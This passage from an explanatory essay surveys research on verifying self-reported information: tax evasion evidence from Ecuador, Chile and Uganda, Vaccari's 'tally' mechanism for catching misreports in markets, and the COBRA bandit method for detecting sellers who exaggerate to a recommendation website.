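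Some of the added costs may have been real. Companies sometimes understate both revenue and costs to look smaller and avoid attention, and 26 percent of returns declared lower costs than the third-party records showed. But Carrillo and colleagues find several signs that companies chose the new costs to cancel out the new revenue. Companies raised their declared costs by almost as much as their declared revenue, even when the revenue adjustment was hundreds of thousands of dollars. The item they changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify without a full audit. Forgetfulness is also an unlikely explanation, since 28 percent of the notified companies had originally declared no revenue.

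Most of the potential tax went uncollected because companies ignored the notices. If every company notified about a 2009 or 2010 return had accepted the authority's figure and changed nothing else, tax payments would have risen by $193 million. The companies that amended their returns accounted for only $23 million of that amount. The notices together raised about $2 million. Some e-mails never arrived, and the authority could not prosecute a company for failing to respond unless it had delivered a written notice by hand.

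### Buyers and sellers who want different records

A value-added tax gives buyers and sellers opposite reasons to lie. In Chile, a company owes 19 percent of its sales minus its purchases. If a mill sells a bakery $1,000 worth of flour, the mill owes $190 on the sale and the bakery deducts $190 from its own bill. The mill would like to leave the sale out of its report, but the bakery wants a receipt. If they both leave it out, the mill saves what the bakery loses, so together they gain nothing.

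This protection ends when the bakery sells bread to a family. The family can't deduct the tax and has no reason to ask for a receipt, so the bakery can hide the sale without anyone's help. It may then want to hide some flour purchases too, because a bakery that buys a lot of flour but reports selling little bread looks suspicious. The mill and the bakery then have a reason to collude.

In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) tested whether the second record deters lying. The Chilean tax authority warned 102,000 randomly chosen companies by letter that it might audit them if it found irregularities. About 306,600 others received no letter. The warned companies paid more tax, but the effect was much weaker on sales to other companies than on sales to consumers.

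If companies had been hiding both kinds of sale equally, the warning should have affected sales to other companies more, because an auditor can check those against the buyer's books. The effect on them was weaker, which suggests that companies were already reporting them more honestly. This evidence is indirect, since the two kinds of sale could differ in other ways. The possibility of a comparison seems to have been enough to make companies more honest, even though most of the records were handwritten books that the authority saw only during an audit.

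A second experiment involved 5,600 very small companies that the authority suspected of evasion. The authority told a random half of them that an audit was coming. Their suppliers then paid more tax than the suppliers of the other half, while their customers did not. The opposing incentives of buyers and sellers would produce this pattern. A bakery that expects an audit wants its flour purchases on record, which forces the mill to declare the sale. If the bakery also declares more of its own sales, its business customers can deduct more.

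The Chilean results don't contradict the Ecuadorian ones. In Chile, a company needed numbered receipts, approved and stamped by the tax authority, to claim its purchases, so it had less freedom to invent costs. *The Panopticon Taxman* describes what happened in Uganda when the tax authority made some companies follow its electronic invoicing rules more strictly, which made their purchases easier to check. They reported 43 percent less in purchases, and the tax they declared rose by nearly 150 percent, mainly because they claimed smaller deductions. (Their reported sales also fell, by 39 percent, and the average company still claimed more in deductions than it owed.)

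Better records still need someone to act on them. IGC's *When enforcement goes digital* (2026) reports that electronic invoicing in Rwanda had little effect on its own but substantially increased tax payments when combined with audits.

### How little a verifier has to announce

The Ecuadorian companies could match the authority's figure because they could change another part of the return. Vaccari (2026), in *Market tallies*, studies a check that a lone liar cannot evade in this way, and finds that it can require very little public information.

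Suppose two people want to sell copies of the same book through a website. One copy is in good condition and the other is damaged, but only the sellers know which is which. The buyers are a collector and someone who just wants to read the book, and only they know which is the collector. The copies are worth nothing to the sellers. The values of the copies to the buyers, from one of Vaccari's examples, are as follows.

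| | Good copy | Damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| Collector | $10 | $5 |
| Reader | $6 | $4 |

The website asks everyone to report their type, pairs buyers with sellers to create the most value, and sets each price at half of what the book should be worth to its buyer. If everyone is honest, the collector pays $5 for the good copy and the reader pays $2 for the damaged one. The seller of the damaged copy would like to call it good, because that would bring in at least $3.

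Before anyone reports, an independent registry announces whether the number of good copies plus the number of collectors is odd or even. The true total is 2, so it announces "even". The website then does the same calculation with the reports and cancels all trade if the result is odd. If the seller calls the damaged copy good, the reported total is 3 and the seller gets nothing instead of $2. Any other single misreport also changes the total by one, so it cancels trade too.

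Vaccari calls such an announcement a tally. It catches every lone misreport if and only if it is separating, which means that changing any one agent's type always changes the tally.

Announcing whether the total is odd or even isn't enough if the books can be in three conditions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. A seller who reports a 0 as a 2 raises the total by two, so an even total stays even. The registry can instead announce the remainder after dividing the total by 3, which changes if any one report changes. In general, with *K* types of seller and *L* types of buyer, the registry numbers both sets of types from zero, adds up everyone's numbers and announces the remainder after dividing by the larger of *K* and *L*.

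To catch every lone misreport, a tally needs at least as many possible values as the larger of *K* and *L*. If everyone else's type is fixed, one seller could still have any of *K* types, and each must produce a different announcement. The same is true of a buyer, who could have any of *L* types. The number of values needed does not depend on the number of participants. With 100 sellers and three conditions, there are 5,151 possible sets of seller counts, but three announcements are enough if there are no more than three types of buyer.

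Everyone hears the tally before reporting, but this doesn't help a lone liar, because no false report is consistent with the tally when everyone else is honest. By contrast, many false tax returns are consistent with a known revenue figure.

The registry may have to inspect every book and know every buyer just to announce whether the total is odd or even. It can't calculate the tally from the reports themselves, because the two would then always match. Vaccari suggests using existing records, audits or independent witnesses instead. The small announcement protects privacy, since the public learns almost nothing about the market.

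The check also detects a lie without identifying the liar, so honest participants lose their trades too. Someone who wasn't going to trade anyway loses nothing by lying and could cancel everyone else's trades. A single honest mistake also cancels every trade. If each of 100 participants had a 1 percent chance of accidentally reporting the wrong type, at least one would do so 63 percent of the time.

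### Groups, and swaps that leave the count unchanged

Two liars can defeat the odd-or-even tally. Suppose the seller of the damaged copy calls it good and the collector claims to be a reader. The reports now show two good copies and no collectors, so the total is still 2. Both books sell for $3, and the dishonest seller gains a dollar. If the website happens to give the collector the truly good copy, the collector pays $3 instead of $5.

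To catch such groups, the tally must change whenever up to *r* agents change their reports in a way that alters the counts. Vaccari calls such a tally *r*-separating. The distance between two sets of counts is the smallest number of reports that would have to change to turn one into the other. A tally is *r*-separating if any two sets of counts whose distance is between 1 and *r* produce different announcements.

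One such tally leaves out one type of seller and one type of buyer, and gives the count of every other type as a remainder after division by *r* + 1. It has at most (*r* + 1)^(*K* + *L* − 2) possible values. For the bookselling website and groups of two, the registry would announce the number of good copies and the number of collectors separately, each as a remainder after division by 3. The true announcement is 1 and 1. The two liars' reports give 2 and 0, so the website cancels the trades. There are nine possible announcements, and the number doesn't grow with the market. (Vaccari doesn't claim that this is the smallest number possible.)

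No tally can catch agents who swap reports, even if the full counts are published. If the collector claims to be the reader and the reader claims to be the collector, there is still one of each.

After the swap, the website sells the good copy to the reader for $5 and the damaged one to the collector for $2. Together, the books are now worth $11 to their buyers instead of $14. The collector's gain falls from $5 to $3 and the reader's from $2 to $1, so they wouldn't agree to this plan. But if each expects the other to lie, neither can do better by telling the truth. A single honest report would change the count and cancel both trades, just as a single lie would if the other person were honest.

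In other markets, agents can gain by swapping reports. Vaccari shows that if swapping reports simply swaps the agents' outcomes, a group gains when its members can form a ring in which each likes the next member's outcome at least as much as their own, and at least one likes it more. If the agents could make side payments, it would be enough for the swap to raise the group's total payoff.

Announcing more information can create new problems. If the registry published the full counts and two agents' lies put the reports two changes away from the truth, no single agent could repair them. Trade would stop, and nobody would have a reason to change their report. With the odd-or-even tally, any one agent could restart trade, though perhaps with false reports.

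To prevent swaps, the verifier has to know something about particular agents. The Ecuadorian records provide this information because customers list each supplier's tax number. If the authority knew only two companies' combined sales, it couldn't tell whether they had swapped figures.

### Peers whose experience covers the claim

A verifier without a registry may still be able to use what it has learned from other agents. *COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) studies a website that recommends one of several sellers to each visitor. Computer scientists call this a contextual bandit problem, because the website chooses repeatedly based on the visitor and the sellers' descriptions, and sees the result only for the seller it recommends. Sellers want as many recommendations as possible, so they may exaggerate, but they can't change how satisfied visitors are with the actual product.

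The website tests each seller using data from all the others:

1. It estimates how satisfied visitors should be with a product like the one described, ignoring the seller's own results.
2. It adds up the lowest plausible scores over all the times it recommended the seller.
3. It compares this with the seller's actual total, plus an allowance for bad luck.
4. If the seller still falls short, the website stops recommending it permanently.

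Suppose other sellers' results suggest that a product should score 8 out of 10, give or take 0.5. After 100 recommendations, it should have at least 750 points, minus up to 30 for bad luck. If it has only 600, the website removes the seller. But if the other products are so different that the estimate is 8, give or take 3, the minimum drops from 750 to 500, and the seller passes.

Verma and colleagues measure this coverage with a constant, *C*. It is at least as large as the greatest factor by which the uncertainty about any product can grow when the website leaves out one seller's data. If sellers exaggerate, the website's total loss from poor recommendations is at most roughly:

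*Cd*√*T* + √(*NT*)

Here *T* is the number of recommendations, *d* is the number of features in each description and *N* is the number of sellers. The average loss per recommendation shrinks toward zero if *C* stays constant, but the formula gives no guarantee if *C* grows as fast as √*T*. The result also assumes that the lies haven't distorted the website's estimates too much, an assumption that can fail when coverage is poor.

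A liar can cause poor coverage. In one of Verma and colleagues' examples, an honest seller's product is worth 0.5 to visitors and a dishonest seller's is worth 0.25, but the dishonest seller claims 1. The website recommends the dishonest seller every time, so it never collects data on the honest one for comparison and keeps losing 0.25 per recommendation. Recommending the honest seller occasionally would solve this case, because the website would learn that a product claimed to be worth 0.5 is worth 0.5, and therefore that one claimed to be worth 1 should be worth 1.

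Trying other sellers doesn't help if the suspect's product has a feature that no other product has. Verma and colleagues point out that the only seller of a product may have little reason to lie, because it may have no rival to displace. But it may still compete with sellers of other products for the same visitors. In another of their examples, the value of a unique product is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its only rival is worth 0.25 on average. By always claiming 1, the seller is recommended every time, including the quarter of cases in which the rival would have been better.

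In simulations with five sellers, one of whom exaggerated, the method lost less than three existing ones. Verma and colleagues leave two problems unsolved, however. The method's test doesn't detect sellers who understate their products. Because these products perform better than described, the website can overestimate similar products and remove an honest seller. Colluding sellers can also distort the data that the website uses to judge each of them.
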